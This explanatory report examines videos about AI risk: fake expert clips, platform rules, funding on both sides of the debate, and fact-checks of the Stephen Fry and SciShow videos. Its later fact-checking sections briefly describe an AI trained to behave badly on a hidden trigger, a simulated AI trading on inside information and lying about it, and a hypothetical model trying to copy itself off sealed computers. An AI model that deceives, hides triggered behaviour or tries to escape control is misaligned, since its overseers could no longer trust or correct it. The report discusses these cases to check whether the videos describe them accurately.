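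Law is one of the better documented topics. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 24 channels that mainly or only post AI-generated courtroom, legal or police videos, with a combined total of over 1.7 billion views. Two channels used a fake Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, to deliver 10- to 15-minute scripts about the legal dangers facing Trump and his allies. These videos recently drew more than a million views. Some videos were labeled as synthetic, but several channels omitted the label or used it inconsistently.

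Fakers have also copied academics. The political scientist John Mearsheimer faced hundreds of deepfakes on YouTube and TikTok, and months of effort did not end the problem, according to the OECD's *US Academic Targeted by AI-Generated Deepfake Videos* (2026). Futurism's *Fauxvi Loeb* describes a channel that cloned the face and voice of the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who confirmed that the videos were fake. Loeb is perhaps the closest parallel to Hinton, because he is a well-known scientist with a startling theory that an interstellar object might be an alien spacecraft.

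The same methods would work for faking speeches by AI researchers. Hinton's many long interviews provide plenty of audio to copy his voice from, and videos of him are already popular. Existential risk may have been too small a niche to interest many slop makers early in 2026, but the war channels switched quickly to whatever was in the news, which in September included extinction. A fake Hinton speech would be inaccurate even if every sentence matched his real opinions, because he never gave it.

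### What do YouTube and TikTok allow?

YouTube allows AI-generated videos but does not pay creators for some of them. The current wording of its rules took effect on 16 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). "Tightens" in that title may be too strong. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) reports a YouTube spokesperson's statement that only the guidance had changed, not the rules.

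Under these rules, a channel can't earn money if its videos seem templated and interchangeable. It also can't earn from videos that rely on emotionally manipulative formulas or exist only to shock people into watching. YouTube also won't pay channels that present an AI-generated person as a human expert on sensitive topics "such as health, legal issues, finances, or politics". The list doesn't include AI risk, but "such as" would let YouTube apply the rule to an AI-generated computer scientist discussing it.

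These rules deal mainly with originality. They rule out payment for deceptive material, such as realistic footage of a celebrity's invented death, but a creator could still earn money from an original, well-told video that greatly exaggerates the chance of extinction or wrongly dismisses it. A channel that only read AI companies' safety reports aloud could lose its income, however accurate it was, because YouTube doesn't pay for readings of other people's work.

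In January 2025, YouTube also announced stricter action against titles and thumbnails that promise something the video doesn't deliver. This catches some clickbait, but alarmist videos often match their titles. For example, a video called "AI will kill us by 2030" doesn't break this rule if the presenter argues that it will.

TikTok leaves more to the viewer. It labels some AI-generated content and bans certain deepfakes, and since November 2025 users have been able to ask for more or less AI-generated content. Its guidelines prohibit false content that may cause "significant harm", but Tang and Wikström found that ordinary AI slop didn't meet that threshold. By November 2025, TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to Kapwing. Most of them may be harmless, and viewers can't tell from a label whether a video's claims are true.

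#### How well does YouTube enforce its rules?

YouTube has removed some very large channels, often after outsiders drew attention to them. By early 2026, 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels on Kapwing's list had been deleted or emptied. Together they had 4.7 billion views. News reports often say that YouTube terminated all 16, but Net Influencer reports that 11 disappeared completely and five remained with no videos. A spokesperson confirmed only that YouTube had terminated "several" channels for spam, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*. About a day after the news site Semafor exposed the political channels with hired actors, YouTube closed the 13 that Semafor had named and seven related ones.

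*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that looks for groups of related accounts instead of judging videos one at a time. In six months, it led to the termination of 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups on a "major" video platform. The platform appears to be YouTube, though Outlook Respawn notes that Google hasn't confirmed this. The number of terminations doesn't show what share of slop channels the system caught, or how many legitimate ones it closed by mistake.

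Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that "faceless" creators, who don't appear in their own videos, say YouTube's crackdown on AI slop penalises them too. YouTube is also testing viewer surveys to identify slop, according to the article. Channels that explain AI safety with animation and a narrator could easily look automated to a hurried reviewer. Surveys might help them, but viewers who dislike a video's message could also call it slop.

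Owners of automated channels have much less to lose. While DFRLab was studying the war network, some channels vanished and similar ones appeared, and 23 of the original 26 were still active in March 2026. YouTube suspended most of the fake Canadian news channels, but by then their videos had over 5 million views. If the 771 videos about Canada cost $3 each and earned $2 per 1,000 views, the owners spent about $2,300 and took in $10,000. YouTube can withhold earnings from channels that break its rules. Doing so quickly would probably discourage these owners more than closing channels they can replace for a few dollars.

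## Who pays for videos that warn about AI or play the warnings down?

Nonprofits and their wealthy donors pay for many of the videos that warn about AI. Technology investors pay creators to argue against regulating AI, and AI companies pay them to promote AI products. Advertising rarely covers the cost of a careful explainer, so creators often need outside funding to make one.

Some of this money buys sponsored content, which a company or campaign group pays a creator to make or include. The rest comes as grants and fellowships, which support a creator's work more generally and are harder for viewers to notice.

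### Who funds the warnings?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs a grant programme for creators and invites proposals for YouTube explainers, daily AI news on TikTok, newsletters about safety research and short series on how advanced AI could affect jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the programme has funded 30 projects and that FLI plans to spend $100,000 a month on it.

FLI has budgeted far more for advertising. In February 2026 it announced a campaign called Protect What's Human, with up to $8 million for the first phase, according to the Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", Huxiu, 2026). The money went first to Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI is best known for warning about extinction, but it is also paying for messages about work and children. The two main advertisements show farmers, carpenters and young parents,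 and almost no technology. The campaign's announcement quotes Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

A public relations firm working on the campaign, People First, recruits teachers, construction workers, parents and veterans to post on their own accounts. It pays per post and accepts people with few followers. Huxiu objects that this makes an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. The objection is fair even if every recruit believes the message, because a viewer who sees twenty such posts may think twenty people each decided on their own to speak up.

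ControlAI pays established creators because its own channel has few viewers. The channel got about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and the SciShow episode got 1.8 million.

The Frame Fellowship trains creators instead of buying particular videos. Its first eight-week course, held in San Francisco from January to March 2026, offered funding, studio space and advice from YouTubers such as Robert Miles. At least 60% of what the fellows posted during the course had to be about AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Frame's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, produced over 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views. The average was about 27,000 views per piece, though a few hits probably account for much of the total.

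Some entire channels run on grants. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Marcus Abramovitch, 2025) lists the costs of several. Rational Animations, which makes animated films, confirmed that it had received $4,395,132 in grants. Abramovitch had found $3.2 million of this in public records, mostly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Someone who looked up the channel's funding could therefore have missed more than a quarter of it.

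AI in Context spent about $126,000 on one video, including staff time. At $2 in advertising revenue per 1,000 views, the video would need 63 million views to cover that.

### Who pays for the other side?

Most of the political money comes through Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reports that it began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, is on the opposite side of the dispute, but The Texas Tribune (2026) also names Brockman as a backer, along with Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir. The super PAC's donations and commitments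 have since passed $140 million.

Much of this money goes to elections and may never affect what anyone thinks about AI. For example, an offshoot of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment but not AI. People worried about AI also fund candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the rival super PAC Public First, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

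Leading the Future pays creators through the nonprofit Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that the nonprofit launched with a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. In April 2026, the marketing agency SM4 began offering lifestyle creators on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. At $2 per 1,000 views, a creator would need 2.5 million views to earn that much from advertising.

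WIRED first reported that influencers were being paid to present Chinese AI as a threat, and IBTimes UK summarises the story in *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Creators could discuss how China's progress might endanger American jobs, data privacy and national security, and viewers would not have learned who was paying. According to *The Influence Machine*, a commentary on WIRED's report, the agency involved looked for women with left-leaning audiences, and one sample script ended with the words "I'm Team USA!!!"

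These scripts replace the fear that AI will escape human control with the fear that China will win the AI race, which makes faster American development the remedy. Frightening content can therefore help campaigns against AI safety rules as well as campaigns for them.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no organisational connection with Leading the Future and had given it no company money. Brockman could still support it with his own money. Palantir and the AI company Perplexity, which is also on the list of backers, declined to comment. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, as arguing that "AI doomerism" would make the United States fall behind.

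#### Influencers on X

Another set of pro-industry campaigns became public in November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who probably earned money for linking to articles about AI. Their links sent readers through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company. Under a 2023 version of the company's terms, creators earn a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up.

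Model Republic found at least two dozen AI campaigns of this kind. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. Most posts didn't mention payment, but one said it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

The tracked links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't identify the client behind each one, and the company declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so it had a reason to examine one side more closely, but it published the data for others to check.

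#### Deals to promote AI products

AI companies pay individual creators much more than Build American AI does. *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the two companies have paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 for campaigns lasting several months. CNBC's source wasn't allowed to discuss the deals publicly, so these figures are less certain than sums in a published contract. A $600,000 deal would cost as much as six months of FLI's creator programme.

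Anthropic buys promotion too. Plunkett reports in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* that the business influencer Megan Lieu said her largest sponsorship had been with the company. She didn't give the amount, but said her biggest contracts are normally worth around $30,000.

Most of these videos show how to use a product and don't discuss catastrophe. In Microsoft's campaign for its Copilot assistant, for example, the influencer Brandon Edelman chats with Copilot about dating, travel and feeling like an impostor (Fortune, 2025). A viewer might come away feeling that AI is harmless, but calling the campaign a reply to warnings about extinction would be a stretch.

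Paying for friendly videos can also backfire. In August 2026 OpenAI took about 30 creators to a luxury resort in New York State, where rooms cost around $2,000 a night. According to Huxiu's *AI公司请达人说好话，得加钱了* (2026; roughly, "AI companies must pay extra for creators' praise"), one creator's video from the trip got fewer than 15,000 views early in the row that followed, while two videos attacking the trip got more than 500,000 between them. One agent said he may now add 20% to 30% to a creator's usual fee when the client is a rich AI company.

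### What did Sabine Hossenfelder say about the offers?

On 5 September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about being offered money to say that AI will kill us. According to Huxiu, she said that people pay for stories of both doom and technological optimism, and that creators seldom disclose the deals. She turned down her own offer, which came from a lobbying organisation that wouldn't reveal its funder. The organisation had already written the script, chosen the papers to cite and decided how frightened she should look.

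Huxiu doesn't name the organisation, so there is no reply from it to compare with her account. *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), describes the approach differently. It attributes the approach to funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with charitable money, and calls their pitch reasonable for other YouTubers.

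4gravitons compares explainers with children's programmes on American public television, which have long taken money from government agencies, foundations and companies. These programmes teach settled facts, so a funder who chooses the topic does little harm. But people rely on journalists to reach independent conclusions. Hossenfelder's viewers want her verdict on disputed ideas, so a grant to promote one idea would compromise it.

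In June 2026 the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, gave SciShow's producer a grant for a series on nuclear risk (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Complexly*, 2026). Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons exist or could kill millions of people, but researchers disagree enormously about whether AI could cause human extinction. An educator who takes money to explain AI's dangers therefore has to decide how much of that disagreement to include.

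The comparison also assumes that the educator stays in control of the video. If the offer came with a finished script and a secret funder, as in Huxiu's version, it would have been improper for an educator too.

Hank Green, who presented the sponsored SciShow episode, defended his work by pointing to the range of people in his unsponsored interviews, including critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI evidently didn't need him to share its view, but people who watched only that episode might not have known that his own view was different.

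### Do creators have to say who paid them?

Video creators usually have to disclose payment when they promote a product, but the rules are much weaker for opinions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects anyone who endorses a product to clearly disclose any connection with the seller that could affect how people judge the endorsement, such as a fee or a free stay at a resort. The commission regulates commerce, however, and a nonprofit that pays for a video about AI policy isn't selling anything.

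Election law also leaves a gap. Super PACs must report their donors and spending and identify themselves in many paid advertisements, but a lifestyle video about China and AI might not mention a candidate or an election. A nonprofit such as Build American AI generally doesn't have to publish its donors, which is why critics call it a "dark money" group.

The platforms' own rules are broader. YouTube tells creators to declare paid promotion, including sponsorships, and then shows viewers a label. TikTok requires a similar label when a creator promotes a brand, product or service for money. It has also long banned paid political advertising, including political posts that creators are paid to make. A creator who is paid to argue against AI regulation could therefore break TikTok's rules even with a label. Both platforms rely heavily on creators to report their own deals.

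Grants are harder to classify. A foundation might pay a creator's rent for a year because it likes her videos about AI. It doesn't order any particular video or see a script, so none of her videos has a sponsor in the ordinary sense. But she knows what kind of video will help her get another grant. A fellow who makes a video about AI a month after the fellowship ends is in the same position.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requires everyone it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which is stricter than the arrangements described for Build American AI's lifestyle videos. But the requirement is a condition of the grant, so FLI has to enforce it itself, and the wording might allow a line in a video description that few people open. The disclosure can also be lost when someone else reposts a clip from the video.

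### How much watching does a dollar buy?

Funders also want to know whether their money works. Abramovitch, working with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, proposed a measure called the quality-adjusted viewer minute. It weights each viewer minute by who is watching and what the video tells them:

**Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm**

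| Factor | What it measures | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Qa, audience | How much influence the average viewer has, where 1 is a random member of the human population | 0.1 to 100 |
| Qf, fidelity | How important the message is and how well the video conveys it, where 1 is an average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 |
| Qm, alignment | How close the message is to the one the funder most wants to spread, where −1 is the exact opposite | −1 to 1 |

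For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Robert Miles's own channel for 31.6 million minutes, assuming they watch a third of each video on average. He gave Miles's audience a score of 12. Fidelity is 1 by definition, and we can set alignment to 1 for a funder who fully agrees with Miles. The channel then has 31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1 = 379 million quality-adjusted viewer minutes, or 379 per dollar at the estimated cost of $1 million.

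Most of Miles's result of 379 comes from his audience score. Abramovitch chose that score after asking people to name AI safety YouTubers. Essentially everyone thought of Miles first, and a few said they worked in the field partly because of him. With the score of 4 that Rational Animations got, Miles's result would fall to 126. The cost is also uncertain, because Abramovitch started from about $300,000 in grants over three years and assumed similar spending over ten.

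#### Which channels came out best?

Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch estimated that a dollar would buy 10 ordinary minutes if spent paying people the average global wage to watch, or about 8 if spent promoting existing videos on YouTube. These comparisons leave out the cost of making the videos. They also mix adjusted and unadjusted minutes, so part of the channels' advantage comes from the scores he gave them.

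AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution did best. Both earn money, which Abramovitch subtracts from their costs. Cognitive Revolution cost an estimated $750,000 and earned $500,000, so he divided its minutes by $250,000, which tripled its score. A channel that broke even would have a cost of zero and an infinite score, which Abramovitch acknowledges "somewhat breaks" his formula. Subtracting income makes sense for a donor deciding where a gift is needed, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to which kind of video teaches people the most per dollar spent.

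Well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes generally did better than long podcasts and short clips. Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips about AI safety on TikTok, soon challenged that finding, saying his score should be 389 per dollar instead of 18. He wrote that Abramovitch had undercounted the time people spent watching his clips by about a factor of ten and had put his costs at $24,000, although he had spent four weeks on a grant of $2,000 a week.

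Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but stood by his treatment of costs. He thought the cost should be $26,000 because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, and even unpaid weeks take someone's time. Trazzi's viewing figures and this higher cost give a score of about 120 per dollar (389 × 8 ÷ 26), which is below the range for good channels but nearly seven times the published score.

Trazzi also found that the 17 million views listed for FLI's podcast covered FLI's whole channel, including very popular films about killer robots and nuclear war. The podcast itself had only about a million. He said viewers of his most popular podcasts watch about 12% of each episode, far less than the assumed third. Errors this large could easily change the ranking, so a funder shouldn't use it to choose between two channels with similar scores.

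#### Is watching the same as learning?

The formula counts a person's hundredth minute of AI safety videos as much as their first, although the first probably teaches them more. Critics also point out that funders want people to act, and minutes watched may be a poor guide to whether they do. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video urging people to email their political representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations reportedly led to far fewer emails, despite 1.4 million views.

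Abramovitch responds that longer viewing makes action more likely, since people rarely change careers because of a one-minute clip. That is plausible, but the email campaign shows that a direct request can matter more than total viewing time. Emails don't measure learning either, because a viewer can send one after misunderstanding the whole video, or learn a great deal and decide that the risk is small.

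The formula doesn't score accuracy separately, so a misleading video that vividly conveys the funder's preferred message could score high on both fidelity and alignment. Build American AI could reverse the alignment scores and use the same formula to find the cheapest way to persuade people that safety rules will help China. To measure learning, a funder would have to test what viewers know before and after watching, including whether they can state the main objections.

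### Is public worry about AI manufactured?

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traces much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count they have spent more than $1 billion.

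Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and thinks AI could bring great benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggest. He also pointed out that a risk doesn't become less real because rich people worry about it.

#### Research money and publicity money

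The $1 billion covers studying the risk as well as publicising it, so it can't all be publicity spending. Technical research takes large sums. In July 2026 the nonprofit Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it the foundation's biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

Published publicity spending is much smaller. FLI's advertising budget, a year of its creator programme, Rational Animations' grants and AI in Context's video add up to about $13.7 million, which is about 1.4% of $1 billion and less than a tenth of the grant to Resolution. The real total must be higher, since it would include ControlAI's sponsorships, the Frame Fellowship and the staff who handle publicity at many other groups. The dates also differ, as FLI announced its advertising after Weiss-Blatt made her estimate.

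Research and publicity overlap, so money for an experiment can end up supporting a viral video. Jeffrey Ladish founded Palisade Research to do research, then decided the field needed more people to explain its findings to the public. But not every research grant should be counted as publicity, because by that standard nearly all science would look like propaganda.

Adding up grants can also count the same money more than once. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that its own figures may do this, for example when Coefficient Giving funds an organisation that appears elsewhere in the same table.

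Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* makes the charge with a far larger number, counting $5.9 billion that donors linked to effective altruism and Anthropic have spent and $37.8 billion that they have pledged. Pledges therefore make up nearly seven eighths of the total, and the report's summary says the money goes to left-of-centre causes as well as AI policy. Pixel Envy called the New York Post's coverage of these figures "deceptive even for them".

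#### Did the money cause the worry?

Sacks's evidence is a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, said that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The gap could have many causes, including the two countries' politics, their job markets and what people feel free to tell a pollster, so the poll doesn't show what American opinion would have been without the donations.

Adelstein observed that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses rather than the catastrophes that worry the donors. According to Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter, as quoted by Reletter, years of "human extinction" narratives similarly "failed to resonate with the public". If that is right, donors who paid for those narratives can't have created most of the public's unease. They could be responsible for more of it if campaigns like Protect What's Human, which features parents and carpenters, turned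 out to work better.

Kayser-Bril (2026) offers a rival theory in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that AI companies flood public debate with possible future dangers. Cigarette companies used a very different strategy, fighting regulation by sowing doubt about the evidence of harm. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no ties to the AI companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.

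Alexander's reply is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that they aren't publicity, because a company or donor can believe a warning and still benefit from spreading it. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and the company's opponents say that the regulations safety groups want would favour it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of that company, raised a different concern about such ties when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some AI safety advocates may be "too cozy" with AI companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

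Weiss-Blatt is right that a small circle of donors pays for much of the organised publicity about existential risk, and viewers deserve to know that. Neither she nor Sacks has shown that this publicity made the public worried. FLI's advertising began in only five states, so researchers could check whether concern about AI rose faster in Iowa and Kentucky than in similar states without the advertisements. A faster rise would be much better evidence than the size of anyone's donations.

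## How accurate are popular videos about AI risk?

Several searches found no systematic study of how accurate videos about AI risk are, so for now the only option is to check individual videos against their sources. Checking a few well-known ones turns up misleading claims both from people who warn about AI and from people who dismiss the warnings. Some critics make bigger mistakes than the videos they criticize.

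### What have researchers measured so far?

The largest project under way, led by Tina Law, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, is analysing more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025, but it doesn't assess their accuracy. According to UC Davis, Law wants to know what information the videos contain, who appears as an expert, how they explain AI and how viewers respond. Her team is still labelling a small sample by hand so that software can sort the rest. Earlier studies don't assess accuracy either. *AI as We Describe It* compares the tone of different platforms and finds YouTube the most positive, while *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* sorts videos by theme.

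Health researchers, by contrast, often score videos. In *Viral but Not Verified*, Ahner, Gharibyan and colleagues (2026) assessed 458 of the most-viewed TikTok videos about intrauterine devices (IUDs), a form of contraception. Two reviewers scored each video out of five, with one point each for having clear aims, using reliable sources, being balanced, pointing viewers to further sources and admitting uncertainty. A physician separately checked doubtful statements against medical guidelines.

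| Who made the video | Videos | Average score out of 5 | Videos with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 108 | 2.9 | 5 (4.6%) |
| Other health workers | 65 | 2.5 | 7 (10.8%) |
| Everyone else | 285 | 1.3 | 32 (11.2%) |

The average score was only 1.8, yet fewer than one video in ten contained a false claim. Nearly half of the videos were personal stories or requests for advice, which can be a poor guide to a medical decision even when they are accurate. Physicians' videos were clearly more reliable, but the difference in false claims could be due to chance.

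Scores like these can be less reliable than they look. In *Accuracy, Reliability, and Quality of YouTube and TikTok Videos*, Bukhari, Altalhab and colleagues (2026) had two dermatologists rate 92 videos about hives. On a scale from 16 to 80, the dermatologists had similar averages (37 and 36) but gave high marks to different videos. Their consistency was only 0.10, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much more (0.77) on a scale that measured only accuracy.

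A more basic problem is that AI risk has no equivalent of a medical guideline. A physician can mark "IUDs are unsafe for everyone" as false, but nobody can do the same for "AI will kill us all" or "AI will never be dangerous", because both are predictions on which experts disagree. Reviewers can still check whether a video reports its evidence correctly.

### Five tests

The table reuses the invented company report from the start, in which a model on sealed computers tried to copy itself in 12 of 100 runs.

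| Test | A claim that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Source: does the cited source support the claim? | "The AI copied itself to another server." (It only tried.) |
| Conditions: does the video keep the conditions of the experiment? | "An AI tried to escape onto the internet." (The computers were sealed.) |
| Probability: does each estimate come from somebody able to give one? | "There is a 12% chance that AI will escape." (Nobody estimated that.) |
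| Disagreement: does the video show that experts disagree? | "Scientists agree that this is how it ends." |
| Sponsor: does the video name whoever paid for it? | A campaign group paid for the video, and viewers never find out. |

The five tests measure only whether a video's evidence supports its claims as strongly as the video suggests. Passing or failing all five doesn't establish whether its conclusions, including those about the future, are true.

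### Where did the "70% risk" come from?

*The $100B plan with "70% risk of killing us all"*, a 16-minute video from 2024 narrated by Stephen Fry, takes the figure in its title from chatbots. Text on screen attributes the 70% chance of extinction to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two leading language models at the time. Fry adds that the work of Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was probably part of "the AI's risk calculations".

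One critic objected that this badly misrepresents how language models work. A chatbot asked for a probability produces a plausible answer based on its training, not necessarily on a calculation. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In one published chat record, the user asks for a version that is more "creative, conversational, entertaining, blunt". The makers disclosed that a newer model gave 40% to 50%, but they then asked it to be completely honest, blunt and realistic, and reported its gloomier reply of a 30% to 40% chance of survival.

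Kauk's later survey of language models seems to strengthen the critic's objection. Kauk used a plain question without asking for bluntness, and the median answer was 10%. Even a typical expensive model gave only about 13%. Newer models didn't give higher or lower estimates than older ones, so the 70% probably has more to do with the prompts than with the year. Kauk tried only one wording, however, so the survey can't settle this. It does show that a single answer is weak evidence of what a model usually says, since the reliability of one run was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the average of five.

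The video therefore fails the probability test in its title. It could have quoted a human instead, since several serious researchers have given frightening estimates, though few as high as 70%.

Some of the video's other claims have a real source but omit important context. Fry says that an Anthropic study found AI deception can be undetectable. In that study, researchers trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A few months later, before the video came out, Anthropic reported that it could detect the same hidden behaviour quite easily by examining the models' internal activity. The critic is right that leaving this out is misleading. But the detection method was tested on models that Anthropic had trained to deceive, so it may not work on deception that arises by accident.

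Fry also describes an AI that traded shares on inside information and then lied about it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran this as a simulation with no real company or money. Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a "70% Risk of Killing Us All"* (2024), an article that recommends the video, does not mention that the trading was simulated. Its readers could easily conclude that an AI had committed a crime on a real stock market.

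The video's complaint that OpenAI broke a promise not to work with militaries is weaker. Another viewer replied that OpenAI had never promised this and had only set a rule for customers, which it later changed. "Promise" is the wrong word, but viewers would be right to conclude that OpenAI had dropped a ban on military use.

The video handles disagreement a little better than its title suggests. Open Culture reports that Fry includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that stopping AI could be a mistake, because AI might prevent some other disaster. That is a good objection to a ban, but it doesn't cast doubt on the danger. The scientists quoted in the article, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, are all worried. Tegmark's description of AI systems as "creepy, super-capable, amoral psychopaths" is an opinion that many of their colleagues would find absurd.

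### Was the SciShow episode fair?

Hank Green presented the episode *We've Lost Control of AI*, which ControlAI sponsored. Judging by its critics' own evidence, the episode was mostly fair, although it changed an important quotation. The most detailed written attack on it is fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025). Carl Brown, a software developer with the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, also made two videos about the episode.

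#### The missing word

Green reads out the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to fromjason.xyz, he reads it almost word for word but omits "extinction", which is also missing from the video's description. If so, the episode misrepresents its source, because the signatories endorsed a claim about extinction and a viewer would think they had endorsed something vaguer.

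This mistake makes the statement less frightening. The essay suggests, without evidence, that Green wanted to worry viewers just enough to make them click on ControlAI's website, but not enough to make them ask questions. It also suggests that he may have been embarrassed. The title errs in the opposite direction by announcing that we have already lost control, when the statement only asks governments to reduce a risk.

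#### Who signed what?

Green says the 2023 statement was "signed by Nobel Prize winners, scientists, and even AI company CEOs". The critic replies in the essay that the "actual statement" signed by multiple Nobel laureates is a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Green is right on this point, because Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the 2023 statement and had Nobel Prizes by the time the episode came out.

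The Red Lines call is a separate document from 2025, so it can't be an original that someone stripped of details. More Nobel laureates did sign it. The source list for Brown's second video, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, names 11 Nobel recipients who signed only the Red Lines call, but three of them aren't laureates themselves and instead held posts in organisations that won the Peace Prize.

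Both critics have a stronger case that SciShow should have mentioned the Red Lines call, which covers disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights as well as engineered pandemics. But it is an odd document to cite against fears of powerful AI, since it contains a warning that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". A viewer who heard both statements would have learned that many prominent people are worried about AI and that their concerns differ.

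#### Brown's other objections

Brown points out that Anthropic had disabled Claude's safeguards for a bioweapon test that Green describes. This matters for the conditions test because viewers could otherwise think the public version of Claude had given the same help. The bioweapon test was still legitimate, since companies switch safeguards off to find out how dangerous a model would be if somebody got around them.

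He also objects to a claim about the International Mathematical Olympiad, citing a report that the organisers had rebuked OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI arranged its own marking and announced a gold-medal score early. Criticism of that conduct is fair, but the episode doesn't show that AI couldn't do the mathematics, because the competition's own markers gave Google DeepMind's system a gold-medal score the same year.

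A third objection, from Brown, is that science channels exaggerate how new and fast AI is by comparing it with the atomic bomb. He notes that less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission in January 1939 and the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, whereas neural networks go back to the 1940s. This history is correct, but it is very weak evidence about how fast AI is improving now. The bomb is also not a reassuring precedent, because fission went from a laboratory discovery to destroying cities within those seven years.

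#### Did viewers know who was paying?

Green recommends ControlAI at the end of the episode, and the description links to the group's campaign tools, so the video meets the basic test of naming its sponsor. fromjason.xyz rightly points out that naming a sponsor isn't always enough. Viewers are used to a phone reviewer stopping for a minute to advertise a screen protector, but this whole video was about the sponsor's cause.

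Rational Animations disclosed more when it announced its own film with ControlAI. It said that Arthur Frost had written the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, adapting a text called *The Compendium*. It also acknowledged "extensive feedback" from ControlAI and made clear that the film argues that the risk of extinction is significant. Readers of the announcement can therefore judge the arrangement for themselves, but it was a written post that most viewers of the film will never see.

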